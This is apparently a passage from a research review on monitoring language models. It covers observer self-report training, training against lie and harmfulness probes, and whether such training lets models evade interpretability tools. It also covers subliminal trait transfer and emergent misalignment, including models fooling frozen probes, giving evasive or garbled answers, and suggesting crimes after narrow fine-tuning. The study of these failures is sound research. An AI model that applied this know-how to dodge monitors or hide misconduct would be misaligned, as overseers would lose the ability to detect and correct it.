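GLM-5.3 did not change and has no access to activations, so its gain of 0.10 after observer training must come from the cases themselves. Part of that gain may come from how the cases were chosen. The researchers left out cases where the assistant behaved inconsistently, and about 48% of the 1,721 cases where the original assistant was sycophantic became ambiguous or unstable after training. The remaining cases may have been the most clear-cut. If easier cases helped the oracle as much as they helped GLM-5.3, they would account for about half of the oracle's gain of 0.19.

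The result for the honesty-trained assistant is evidence that observer training changed the activations too. GLM-5.3 improved by 0.09 on that assistant but the oracle did not improve, so easier cases don't automatically help an oracle. The researchers conclude that observer training, unlike honesty training, made the activations easier to decode. The honesty studies lacked this comparison of activations, which gives some reason to expect more from training on questions about the model's behaviour than from general honesty training.

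Honesty training may have produced an improvement that the oracle couldn't detect, because the oracle had learned to read the original model, much like a frozen probe. The best honesty training used a learning rate ten times as high as observer training did, so it may have shifted the activations further from those the oracle could read. Fine-tuning affected many of Duan's frozen probes in this way.

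An oracle may also answer from something other than the feature developers care about. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) points out that an oracle can reconstruct the surrounding text from the activations and then answer from that. A higher score would then mean that the conversation was easier to judge or reconstruct, not that the model represented sycophancy more clearly.

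The case for better activations looks weaker in another version of the experiment. When the researchers trained the assistant to answer the questions itself, without a separate observer, GLM-5.3's mean AUROC on the new assistant rose from 0.828 to 0.873. The oracle's rose less, from 0.796 to 0.828, so easier cases could explain all of its gain. False claims to have run code also became much harder for the oracle to detect, and its score on them fell from 0.858 to 0.684. Training with a separate observer left that score almost unchanged, at 0.854.

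The improvement from asking the assistant directly averaged 0.12, far more than GLM-5.3 gained. Both roles use the same weights, so the assistant probably learned to report on itself from the observer's training, though the changed cases may have contributed.

### Separating the explanations

Researchers could separate these effects by running the original and trained models on the same conversations. Sycophancy is a good place to start because the two models often behaved alike. Both were sycophantic in about 750 cases and neither was in about 1,560. Since many replies are "yes" or "no", the two models will often have produced the same words.

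For each model, the researchers would fit fresh linear probes on some of the conversations and test them on the rest. They would also ask each model about its conduct, and test GLM-5.3 on both the old and the new replies. The explanations predict different results:

| Explanation | Fresh probes, same text | Model's own answers, same text | GLM-5.3, new text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour is easier to recognise | No gain | No gain | Gain |
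| Self-reporting spread to the assistant | No gain | Gain | No gain |
| Activations are easier to read | Gain | Possible gain | No gain |

More than one explanation could be right, and this experiment would then show how much each contributes. Linear probes are important here because, unlike an oracle, they can't reconstruct and interpret a whole conversation. The probes would also need to be tested on kinds of misconduct they were not fitted on.

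The study also lacks a control with equal training on questions that aren't about the model. Honesty training is only a partial control, because it used different data and a different learning rate. A closer control would train the observer role on the same number of questions about another model's replies, with the same distillation. If monitoring improved just as much, the benefit would come from practice at judging conversations, or from fine-tuning in general. A run with distillation alone would show whether the observer's questions were needed.

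Questions about the model might plausibly improve its features. A few latent variables, such as the persona the assistant has adopted or its tendency to please the user, could determine the answers to thousands of questions about its behaviour. Vafidis and colleagues proved that, in a similar situation, a network must represent the variables its tasks depend on. The observer's questions also come after the text they concern, which may help. But nobody has shown that a fine-tuned language model comes close to meeting the proof's conditions.

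Even if this account is right, the observer's questions, like the honesty quiz, are not strictly unrelated to misconduct detection. They would help because they depend on some of the same variables, as in ordinary multi-task learning.

### Explanations that follow changing behaviour

A model that learns to explain its behaviour may keep describing its old behaviour after further training has changed it. Guo, Ruis and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-8B in *Introspective Coupling* (2026). They recorded how removing a hint changed the original model's answers to multiple-choice questions, then trained the model to explain these effects. The training also changed how the model responded to hints, so some of the explanations it had learned became outdated.

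Where the model's old and new behaviour needed different explanations, it gave the one that fitted its new behaviour 79% of the time. The figure was 82% for moral judgements of online posts and 63% for refusals. The explanations fitted the new behaviour better only when the training included a penalty for departing from the original model's behaviour. Without the penalty, they fitted the old behaviour better. The penalty has much the same purpose as the observer's distillation.

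Guo and colleagues also taught the model made-up answers to nonsense questions while training it to explain its answers to real ones. Its training included no explanations of the nonsense answers, but it correctly explained how a hint affected its answers to the nonsense questions 90.5% of the time. Developers may therefore not need to rewrite the explanations each time they teach the model something new.

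To see what had changed inside the model, the researchers copied activations from one question into another and measured the effect on the answer and on the explanation. Across layers and tokens, the correlation between the two effects was 0.89 in the model trained with the penalty, 0.53 in the model trained without it, and 0.20 in the original model. So training led the model to use many of the same activations for choosing an answer and for explaining it.

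This is encouraging for monitoring, since features that affect behaviour should be more likely to survive later training. But Guo and colleagues didn't test whether probes could read the shared features more easily. The result was also less clear for the answer the model would give without the hint. Copying activations changed that answer and the explanation together in one direction but not the other, and the researchers don't know why.

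The observer may not follow changes in behaviour as well as these models do. It was trained using LoRA with a rank of 32. The rank limits how many independent directions each weight update can have. In the experiments on Qwen3-8B, explanations fitted the new behaviour better than the old only at ranks of 96 and above, though this threshold could differ for a larger model and different tasks. The observer did slightly worse on the new assistant than on the original. This could be because it tends to describe the original, but the difference is too small to tell.

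Guo and colleagues also replaced Qwen's training explanations with ones that described a Llama model. The accuracy of Qwen's explanations fell from 88% to 69%, but they still matched its own behaviour better than Llama's. This complicates the proposed control for the observer study. A model trained on questions about another model might learn something about itself, so a gain in the control would not prove that self-knowledge is irrelevant. The researchers would also have to measure how well the control model predicts its own behaviour.

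### Harder cases for an observer

The observer study used a single model, and in the test conversations the assistant replied without reasoning first. The monitors only had to choose between fixed answers, such as whether the assistant had lied. The researchers did not measure how accurately the observer explains in its own words what the assistant did, although answering open questions is one of its main attractions.

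The test for lies under pressure also had equal numbers of lies and honest answers, but only 73 of the 4,056 clear cases the researchers found (1.8%) were lies. The observer's AUROC on this test was 0.814. With lies at 1.8% of cases, a developer who wanted to catch most of them would get many more false alarms than correct ones.

The researchers also did not test the observer on models that had acquired hidden objectives through fine-tuning. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) address this problem more directly in *Introspection Adapters*. They fine-tune many copies of a model to have different known behaviours, then use these copies to train an adapter that gets models to describe what they have learned. Their method needs examples of implanted behaviours, whereas the observer can learn from a model's ordinary replies.

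The observer and the assistant share weights, which could be a weakness if the assistant is misaligned. Training the observer changed the assistant, so training that makes the assistant deceptive could also make the observer less honest. The researchers therefore advise against using the observer's reports to train the assistant, since doing so might teach it to evade the observer.

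## Using the monitor's own score as a training objective

*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* advises developers not to train the assistant on its observer's reports. A developer could create the same kind of loop by penalising the model whenever a probe's score suggests that it is lying. This penalty would be an auxiliary objective, but not an unrelated one, since it targets the property that the probe looks for.

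Using the monitor's score as a training objective also casts doubt on the fifth premise, that the features do not change in response to the monitor. They couldn't change in the 2012 experiments, because the inputs were fixed and training changed only the predictors. But fine-tuning a language model changes the weights that compute its activations, so training can lower a probe's score either by making the model stop lying or by changing the activations that accompany its lies.

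### A penalty on the probe's score

Researchers at ETH Zurich and in Tübingen tested this on lies and on harmful answers in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026). They began by fitting probes to labelled answers. A linear probe gives each token a score z, and a score above 0 means that the answer looks like a lie. They then fine-tuned the model with LoRA. At each step, the model answered 16 prompts, half of which called for a lie or a harmful answer, and training adjusted its weights to reduce

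average[max(0, 1 + z)] + β·KL

The first term is a hinge loss. It is zero for a token whose score z is −1 or lower, and 1 + z otherwise. In the earlier probe example, lie A had a score of 4, so its loss would be 5, while honest answer C had a score of −2, so its loss would be zero. Once a token's score is below −1, this term stops lowering it, so the rest of the model's activations can vary without affecting the loss.

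The second term, the KL divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities for each token have moved from the original model's. Suppose the original model gives "yes" a probability of 80% and "no" 20%, and the new model gives them 60% and 40%. The divergence is 0.8·log(0.8/0.6) + 0.2·log(0.2/0.4), or about 0.09. In the honesty experiment β was 16, so a shift of this size on every token would add about 1.5 to the loss. The researchers calculated this term only on ordinary requests, so it protects the model's general abilities without tying the model to its old answers on prompts that invite a lie.

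They compared frozen probes with probes updated after every step. To update a probe, they ran the changed model on the same labelled answers, saved the new activations, and continued training the probe from its current weights. In a third version, they retrained the probe from scratch after each step, which worked about as well as updating it.

### What happens with a frozen probe

To get harmful answers, the researchers used a Mistral model with no safety training and a Llama model whose tendency to refuse they had removed. They scored the answers to 100 harmful requests from 0 (harmless) to 1.

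With frozen probes, the probe loss fell to zero, but both models still gave a lot of harmful help, and their harmfulness scores stayed above 0.40 for every type of probe.

The earlier example with four answers shows how this can happen. The probe has weights (2, −1) and b = −1. Suppose that training adds (−2, 1) to the activations of every answer, whether it is a lie or not:

| Case | Truth | Activations before | Score before | Activations after | Score after |
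|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | lie | (3, 1) | 4 | (1, 2) | −1 |
| B | lie | (1.5, 1) | 1 | (−0.5, 2) | −4 |
| C | honest | (1, 3) | −2 | (−1, 4) | −7 |
| D | honest | (2, 1) | 2 | (0, 2) | −3 |

The average hinge loss falls from 2.5 to 0, and with a threshold of 0 the probe no longer flags anything. But every score has dropped by the same amount, so the order of the cases is unchanged and the AUROC is still 0.75. A developer who tracked only the AUROC would not notice that the probe had stopped flagging cases. Lowering the threshold to −5 would restore its old performance, but the developer would need labelled answers from the changed model to know that.

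The real models showed much the same pattern. The average scores of harmful and harmless answers fell together until the harmful ones dropped below the fixed threshold, but the two groups remained separable. The models still contained the information about harmfulness that the frozen probe no longer detected. New probes fitted after training had AUROCs between 0.85 and 0.90 for harmfulness, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 for the original models.

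### What happens when the probe follows the model

Updating the probe can cancel a uniform shift. In the example, refitting could change b from −1 to 4, which would return all four scores to their old values and the loss to 2.5. To reduce the loss for more than one step, the model must either write answers that resemble honest ones or blur the difference between lies and honest answers until no probe can find it.

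With updated probes, harmfulness fell substantially. The researchers also trained Qwen3-14B, a model that reasons before it answers, to be more honest. They trained the probes on the part of Liars' Bench in which a model is instructed to deceive, and tested the model on 100 prompts from MASK, which checks whether a model under pressure contradicts beliefs it has already stated. The model's honesty score rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with a single linear probe, 0.70 with a set of nonlinear probes and 0.75 with a set of linear ones. The model did as well as before on tests of knowledge, arithmetic and following instructions.

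Training lasted only 30 steps of 16 prompts, so the model wrote 480 answers. With 100 test prompts, each honesty score has a standard error of about 0.05. The improvement over the original model is therefore probably real, but the differences between types of probe could be due to chance. The researchers also chose which training step to analyse by its honesty score on the same 100 prompts, which probably makes the gains look somewhat larger than they are.

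It is harder to say what the model learned. In one example, a user demanded a forceful article proving that *T. rex* never existed. The original model wrote it, while the trained model insisted that the dinosaur was real. The trained model's response is more honest but also less compliant, and all the labelled lies came from a model following instructions to deceive. A higher score could therefore reflect some of each, as with GPT-4.1's confessions about its hidden objectives. The model's score on ordinary instructions stayed steady, so it probably did not become less obedient in general, but it could still have become less willing to comply with this kind of demand.

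A model can also get a low probe score without giving a good answer. The models trained against harmfulness gave explicit refusals to at most 1% of harmful requests. When asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, the Llama model said that a "bomb" is an exceptionally tasty dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. Other answers, especially Mistral's, were empty or garbled. In the honesty experiment, the answers stayed coherent and on topic.

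### Whether fresh probes can still detect lies

After the honesty training, newly fitted linear probes separated lies from honest answers with an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99 on new examples of the kind they were fitted on. The AUROC for the original model was 0.99. The researchers conclude that training against an updated probe can improve behaviour without making the model harder to audit.

For the question of whether training can *create* readable features, this result says little. At 0.99, there was almost nothing left to improve. A smaller test on four sets of data, each with 100 lies and 100 honest answers, included one with more room:

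| Test data for the fresh probe | Original model | Trained with one linear probe | Trained with a set of nonlinear probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same kind as the probe's training data | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Answers to the fine-tuning prompts | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Another part of Liars' Bench | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| MASK | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.69 |

On MASK, fresh probes were mediocre before training and scored 0.04 lower afterwards. That drop is about one standard error, so it may be noise, but there is no sign of a gain. Training preserved the readability that the model already had. By contrast, the activation oracle in the observer study got better at detecting misconduct after training that did not use its scores.

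The other three rows come from Liars' Bench and involve models instructed to deceive someone. Detectors in earlier studies also did well on instructed lies but much worse on lies that nobody had asked for. MASK is the only row that differs much from the probe's training data.

Another limitation is that the labelled examples existed before training began, and the original model wrote the answers to the fine-tuning prompts. A fresh probe's high score therefore shows that the trained model still represents those earlier lies distinctly. But a monitor needs to catch the lies that the model tells after training, and at least a quarter of the trained model's MASK answers still did not count as honest. If training had changed how the model represents its own remaining lies, most of these tests would not detect the change. A better test would collect new lies from the trained model and measure how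 well a fresh probe, fitted on other kinds of lie, detects them.

In a similar case, the Llama model answered a harmful request with a dessert recipe. A fresh harmfulness probe rated this answer harmless on average but gave its highest scores to the word "bomb". The researchers take this as a sign that the harmful concept is still detectable, but the probe could equally be responding to dangerous vocabulary, which would be a nuisance feature in a recipe.

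In the MASK results, probes fitted on instructed lies were poor at detecting lies told under pressure, yet training against such probes made those lies less common. A probe may therefore help reduce a kind of misconduct even if it is too weak to monitor for it, and judging the probe only by its AUROC on the new kind of case could underestimate its value in training.

The angle between the old and new probes is harder to interpret. During the harmfulness training, the updated linear probes turned by as much as about 90 degrees. This doesn't necessarily mean that the model moved harmfulness somewhere completely different, because probes for the same property can point in quite different directions even when the model doesn't change. Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, fitted ten probes on different samples of the same kind of data from one model, and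 the average cosine between them was 0.25, an angle of about 76 degrees. Developers should therefore judge a change in a model's features by how well old and new probes perform, not by the angle between them.

### Choosing between answers with a probe

Wehner and Fritz studied toxic language in Gemma-3-1B, a small model with no alignment training. They tried two ways to use a probe's score, which put very different pressure on the model's activations.

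In the first, the model wrote five responses to each of 10,000 toxic comments. The probe scored the responses, and Wehner and Fritz paired the one it rated least toxic with the one it rated most toxic. They trained the model on these pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the preferred response in each pair more likely and the rejected one less likely, relative to the original model. For comparison, they built pairs with an ordinary text classifier.

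In the second, they fine-tuned the model to predict toxic comments and added a penalty to the loss:

L = L(text) + λ·p

where p is the probability of toxicity according to a frozen probe. This could be useful to developers who want a model to learn from unfiltered text without picking up its tone.

The table gives the share of toxic responses after training. Before training, the share was 22% to 23%. The table also gives AUROCs for the probes used in training, for held-out probes that Wehner and Fritz fitted before training but didn't use in it, and for fresh probes. In the run without a penalty, the first set served only as a comparison.

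| Training | Toxic responses | Probes used in training | Held-out probes | Fresh probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, text classifier | 11% | – | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| DPO, one probe | 14% | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| DPO, ten probes | 15% | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |
| Supervised, no penalty | 38% | 0.974 | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| Supervised, one probe | 35% | 0.942 | 0.947 | 0.973 |
| Supervised, ten probes | 35% | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.957 |

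Preference training reduced toxicity and left the probes working. Supervised training with the penalty weakened the probes used in training only modestly, and fresh probes did about as well as they did without the penalty. The penalty also had little effect on toxicity, which rose to 35% with it and 38% without it, a difference of three responses out of 100.

Wehner and Fritz suggest that DPO preserved the probes because the model had to keep the features that distinguish preferred responses from rejected ones. But the probe only chose the pairs before training, and the DPO loss contains only the probabilities of the two texts. The model therefore received no information about its own activations during training, just as if a text classifier had chosen the pairs. A simpler explanation is that DPO did not directly push the model's activations away from the probe. In supervised training, the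 penalty does, because each update follows the gradient of the probe's score back into the model.

The simpler explanation doesn't account for the low scores after DPO with the text classifier, but those could have other causes. Wehner and Fritz ran each version once and describe the results as noisy. A less toxic model also produces fewer toxic responses to fit and test a fresh probe. Their model is very small, and toxicity is easy to see in the text, so a probe adds little. The case for training with a probe is much stronger for lies, and the test is also harder, because developers often can't tell from the text whether the behaviour really improved.

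They also suggest why the supervised penalty lowered AUROC so little. Training pushed all the scores down but mostly kept their order, as in the example with four answers, so a lower threshold would recover much of the lost accuracy. This agrees with the results for frozen probes in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*. In both studies, an old probe's performance at its old threshold poorly predicted what a newly trained probe could detect.

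### Should developers train on interpretability signals at all?

In March 2025 the writer Zvi Mowshowitz called training against interpretability tools "the most forbidden technique". According to the ETH Zurich and Tübingen researchers, he argues that developers should never do it, because a model may learn to evade the tools people use to audit it without behaving any better. Eliezer Yudkowsky had made the argument more briefly in *AGI Ruin*, an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He wrote that training against a detector of bad thoughts favours both better thoughts and bad thoughts that are harder to detect, so "optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability". Other studies have found that models can learn to evade detectors when training rewards evasion.

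Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, opposes a ban on this research. In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026), he points out that all training optimises some imperfect stand-in for good behaviour. Developers already accept this when they train on a model's outputs, and he sees no fundamental reason to treat its activations differently. He adds that some goals may be easier to specify using activations, such as behaving well for the right reasons rather than because someone is watching. He doesn't know whether using these methods on the most advanced models would do more good than harm, and he wants experiments to find out.

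Nanda thinks the strongest objection is that interpretability should serve as a test set. Machine learning researchers keep some data out of training because a model's score on its training data doesn't reliably predict how it will perform elsewhere. Similarly, a lie detector's readings remain independent evidence about a model if nobody trains on them. One reader replied to Nanda's post that after training on activations, an absence of visible misconduct might only mean that the activations had become misleading. The reader also worried that companies would put the burden of proof on the wrong side by adopting any method that seemed to work unless someone had already shown it to be harmful.

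Nanda answers that activations can support many tools. Training might spoil linear probes but leave nonlinear probes or activation oracles intact, or spoil probes for one concept but not for others. He also doubts that the test set is very useful yet, because he doesn't trust any existing lie detector. The probe results on MASK and on uninstructed lies support that doubt. But a detector that works poorly today could become useful later, and routinely training on it would make its improvement harder to measure.

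The ETH Zurich and Tübingen experiments later tested several of his predictions. He expected that developers could probably fit a new probe after training against a frozen one, which was correct for harmfulness. He also correctly expected regular refitting to make the method more effective. But he worried more about refitted probes than frozen ones, because each refit closes off another easy way to satisfy the penalty. He argued that such training, if continued for long enough, would produce a model that no probe can read.

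The experiments did not show this, but they were short, at 30 steps for honesty and 50 for harmfulness. The clearest hint of it came when the researchers fitted a new probe from scratch after every step. Harmfulness then became harder to read in some of the later layers, though the best layer still gave an AUROC of at least 0.84. The researchers leave open what would happen under stronger optimisation. Developers therefore face a trade-off, because the frozen probes left the models easy to read but didn't fix their behaviour, and the probes that did fix it apply the kind of pressure that worries Nanda most.

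The difficulty of learning good behaviour probably matters too. Nanda argues that training tends to take the easiest route to a lower loss, so fooling the probe only has to be harder to learn than behaving well. Qwen3-14B already gave honest answers to nearly half of the MASK prompts, so honesty was easy for it to learn. A model that could succeed at its task only by deceiving someone would have much more to gain from fooling the probe.

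Developers can compromise by training on some signals and keeping others for testing. *The Most Forbidden Technique Is Not Always Forbidden* (2026) reviews the evidence and recommends that developers always keep validation measures that are uncorrelated with the ones they train on. Auxiliary tasks that don't use a monitor's score fit this rule well, because their loss doesn't reward a model for lowering the score. They can still shift a model's features by accident. Ordinary fine-tuning did this and degraded many of Duan's frozen probes, but newly trained probes recovered most of the lost performance.

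Keeping a monitor out of training may not be enough to preserve its accuracy. *Held-out monitors sometimes degrade even when not trained*, from Aether Research, describes preliminary experiments in which a model could cheat on coding problems. Training against one monitor sometimes made others worse at distinguishing cheating from honest work, including monitors of a different type. In other cases, the remaining monitors improved. The experiments used one model and one environment, and the error bars were wide, so the results don't show which combinations are safe. They suggest that developers should test a held-out monitor on known cases before relying on it. Testing it repeatedly during training would catch problems sooner, but if developers stop or adjust training whenever the monitor gives a bad result, they begin to train on that monitor too.

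## Vetting auxiliary data for unwanted traits

Auxiliary data can give a model unwanted traits even if developers keep the monitor's score out of training. Much of this data comes from other models. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, wrote many of the observer's training questions. Vetting the data before training can miss a trait completely, because a model can pick up traits from data that never mention them.

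### Traits carried by numbers

In 2025, Cloud, Le and colleagues reported that one language model can pass a preference to another through lists of numbers, an effect they called subliminal learning.

In the experiment, researchers instruct a teacher model that it loves cats, for example. They ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers and discard any answer that contains anything else. They then fine-tune a student, a copy of the same model that never sees the instructions, on about 10,000 of the remaining answers. When asked about its favourite animal, the student often names cats more frequently than it did before fine-tuning. The same method can transmit misaligned behaviour.

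Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5-7B and found that the effect depends heavily on the training set-up. The original model named wolves 8.9% of the time. After training on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher, the rate was 20.8% with a LoRA rank of 8, 50.4% with a rank of 32 and 22.0% with a rank of 256. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. The rank-32 student's 50.4% rate was measured under the system prompt used in training. With no system prompt, the rate was only 12.9%, so a developer who tested the student without that prompt could easily miss the trait.

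In *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) passed on animal preferences through eight kinds of data besides numbers, including lists of minerals, answers to common-sense questions and summaries of news stories. They filtered the data with fixed rules and then with GPT-4.1, but at least some preferences still got through in every kind of data. The strength of the effect varied a lot. News summaries transmitted a love of whales to the student model almost perfectly but didn't transmit a love of giraffes.

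### Why the starting point matters

Cloud, Le and colleagues also proved that when a student and its teacher start with the same weights, a small enough training step towards the teacher's answers can't move the student's weights away from the teacher's, whatever the questions are about.

A model with two weights, a and b, shows why. Suppose both weights start at 0, the model's score for "owl" as its favourite animal is 2a + b, and its answer to a number question is a − b. Training the teacher on the animal question moves a to 0.2 and b to 0.1, which raises its owl score from 0 to 0.5 but also changes its answer to the number question from 0 to 0.1.

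The student starts with a and b at 0 and is trained only to output 0.1. Gradient descent takes it to a = 0.05 and b = −0.05. Its owl score rises to 2×0.05 − 0.05 = 0.05, so its preference for owls increases slightly, although it was never trained on animals.

The more the teacher's training changed the number answer, the further the student's weights move. The dot product of the two models' weight changes is therefore proportional to the square of the change in that answer, so it can't be negative. It is zero only if the teacher's training left the number answer unchanged, as it would if that answer were a − 2b. The two questions would then be unrelated in the strict sense, with that sense applied to weights instead of inputs.

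If the student is a different model, its weights may have different effects. If its owl score is −2a + b, for example, learning the same number answer would lower the score to −0.15.

The theorem covers a single small step, so it doesn't predict how strongly a trait will transfer over thousands of steps. But it shows how much language models differ from the linear predictors of 2012, where the identity labels affected the emotion predictors only through the orthogonality penalty. Tasks in a language model share most of their weights, so training on one can change the answers to another even if no label connects them.

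A shared starting point matters a great deal in practice, but it isn't strictly necessary. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, compared many pairs of small Pythia models. For each pair, they counted the training runs in which the student named the teacher's animal more often than any control student did:

| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median rise in those runs |
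|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same initial weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different initial weights, same order of training data | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |

Training all of a model's weights also produced transfer, so the effect isn't limited to LoRA. Developers can reduce the risk by getting auxiliary data from a model unrelated to the one they are training, but they can't rule it out.

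Scrambling the data isn't a complete solution either. According to *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026), earlier studies destroyed the signal by shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the text. But when Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones that matched only their overall frequencies, students from the Pythia family of models still showed 40% to 92% of the original effect, and those from the OLMo family showed 5% to 36%.

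### Broad changes from narrow data

When training data does contain something bad, a model can learn much more from it than the examples show. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. GPT-4o then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. On a selected set of these questions, it did so about 20% of the time, while the original model never did. They called this emergent misalignment. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that neither secure code nor insecure code presented as educational had this effect. The code's apparent purpose therefore mattered as well as its flaws.

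Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced the result in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) and extended it to incorrect answers in eight fields, including health, law, science and car maintenance. Training GPT-4o on incorrect answers in any of these fields made it broadly misaligned, while training it on correct answers to the same questions did not. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank.

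These results raise a concern about Li and colleagues' honesty quiz, which also trains a model to give wrong answers to science questions. The admissions that follow might protect the model as the educational framing did, but developers would need to check.

Vetting for incorrect or harmful content would remove the insecure code and the bad advice but miss other data that has a similar effect. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained a model to express unpopular tastes, such as a love of out-of-tune recorder solos, and the model also became misaligned on other subjects. Training on popular tastes did not have this effect.

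Emergent misalignment is far from universal. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, and mostly in very large ones. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that it was sensitive to small details of the training data. So if a developer trains one model on a dataset and finds no problem, the dataset may still be unsafe for another model.

### A feature that tracks the change

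Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues looked for the cause inside GPT-4o using a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Theirs had learned 2.1 million features from GPT-4o's activations on ordinary pretraining text.

The researchers ran the model on 44 test questions before and after the harmful fine-tuning, and selected the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most. To test which of these affected behaviour, they added each feature's direction to the activations of the original model and subtracted it from those of the misaligned models. A "toxic persona" feature, which responds in ordinary text to the speech of morally questionable characters, had one of the strongest effects. Adding it made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, and subtracting it made the misaligned models behave better. The rise in this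 feature perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones.

The feature could also give an early warning. When the researchers mixed good and bad examples, the feature became clearly more active with 5% bad data. Misconduct appeared in their behavioural test only when bad data reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code. The feature was also more active in a model trained to cheat on coding problems, although that model scored 0% on the test of misalignment.

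Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues therefore found a feature that monitors can use, the toxic persona, but nobody designed the training to produce it. GPT-4o already had the feature, and the narrow training made it more active. The researchers also knew which misconduct they were looking for, which made the feature easier to find than it would be in many real cases. When they ranked the features using only the fine-tuning data, the toxic persona was still among the top 100, but they would have had to interpret those features one by one to notice it.

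### Checking data against trait directions

Persona vectors are directions like these that developers can use to check data *before* training. Chen and colleagues introduced them in 2025, and the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains how they work. A developer describes a trait, such as malice, in words and collects the model's activations when it shows the trait and when it doesn't. The persona vector is the difference between the average activations in the two cases.

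To vet a training example, the developer measures how far the activations on its answer lie along the persona vector, then subtracts the same measurement for the model's own answer to the same prompt. Suppose a user asks for a villain's speech. The training answer scores 3.0 for malice and the model's own answer would score 2.9, so training on the example should change the model little. A piece of bad car advice might score only 1.2, but if the model's own answer would score −0.4, the difference is 1.6, which makes the car advice more worrying than the speech.

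According to the textbook, this check finds problems that language models miss when vetting content. However, a developer has to think of a trait before making a vector for it.

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, tested a related method that looks for the effects of a whole dataset. They averaged a model's activations over the training examples and added a multiple of this average to its activations while it answered questions about its preferences. If its answers shifted, they predicted that training would shift them in the same direction. They tested this on four datasets, each designed to make a model favour something the data didn't mention. The table shows how often Qwen3-14B named each favourite:

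| Favourite | Before training | Forecast | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

A keyword search and a content check by GPT-4o found nothing in any of these datasets, so the forecasts were an improvement on those checks. But the method greatly underestimated the shift towards Reagan and predicted the wrong direction for New York. The results also make the method look somewhat better than it is, because Wang, Xu and colleagues tried several multiples of the average and reported the best.

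The New York result may reflect fine-tuning in general more than that dataset. Training on ordinary data without the bias reduced the model's preference for New York even further, to 0.8%. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) also found that preferences drift during training on unbiased data, and that the ones a model expresses most often drift the most. To measure a dataset's effect, developers therefore need to compare the trained model with both the original and a model trained on similar but unbiased data.

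### Finding a trait nobody has named

In June 2026, *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* reported that no method had been shown to find an unknown trait in a real model's training data before training. That September, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) published a method that came much closer to doing this, in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*. The method assumes that if a prompt gave the teacher its trait, that prompt should be the best possible explanation of the teacher's answers.

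One method keeps the model's weights fixed and learns 128 "soft" tokens, lists of numbers that replace the system prompt and make the training data as predictable as possible. It then asks the model for many sentences that put this prompt into words, and a search keeps those that best predict the data. When the data were number sequences written by teacher models with a preference for cats, dogs, eagles or owls, the recovered prompt named the right animal in 18 of 20 runs, while seven standard methods for finding prompts never did.

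The method also found traits in data that did not pass them on to the student. It can therefore flag a dataset that is harmless in one training run but might cause harm in another. The main tests used traits that came from a short prompt, the case the theory covers. A trait the teacher acquired during its own training may be harder to put into words.

Egan and colleagues look for unknown traits after training instead. They fine-tune copies of a model on several datasets from the same teacher and compare the changes in weights. Each task needs different skills, but the teacher's trait should push the weights in much the same direction every time. Suppose three datasets change the weights by these amounts along two directions:

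| Dataset | Trait direction | Skill direction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 2 |
| 2 | 1.1 | 10 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 6 |
| Average | 1 | 6 |
| Variance | 0.02 | 10.67 |

The average change points mostly towards the skill. Dividing each average by its variance gives 50 for the trait and 0.56 for the skill, so the result points almost entirely towards the trait. The full method does the same without needing the two directions in advance.

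In tests on Qwen2.5-7B, removing this direction from a model's changes suppressed the animal preference without harming its performance on the task. A large change along the same direction made the model mention the animal in answers to unrelated questions, so a developer could identify the trait. But the researchers used the same system prompt to give the teacher its trait in every dataset, which favours a method that relies on consistency. The method could miss a trait that appears only in certain situations.

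### Traits that reward favours by accident

Vetting is harder for reinforcement learning, because the model writes the answers during training. In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) show that a reward for one thing can also change traits that happen to accompany it. If a trait's score s for a given answer stays fixed, its average changes in each step by

ΔT = Cov(ω, s)

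where ω is the factor by which the step multiplies the probability of that answer. This is a form of the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection.

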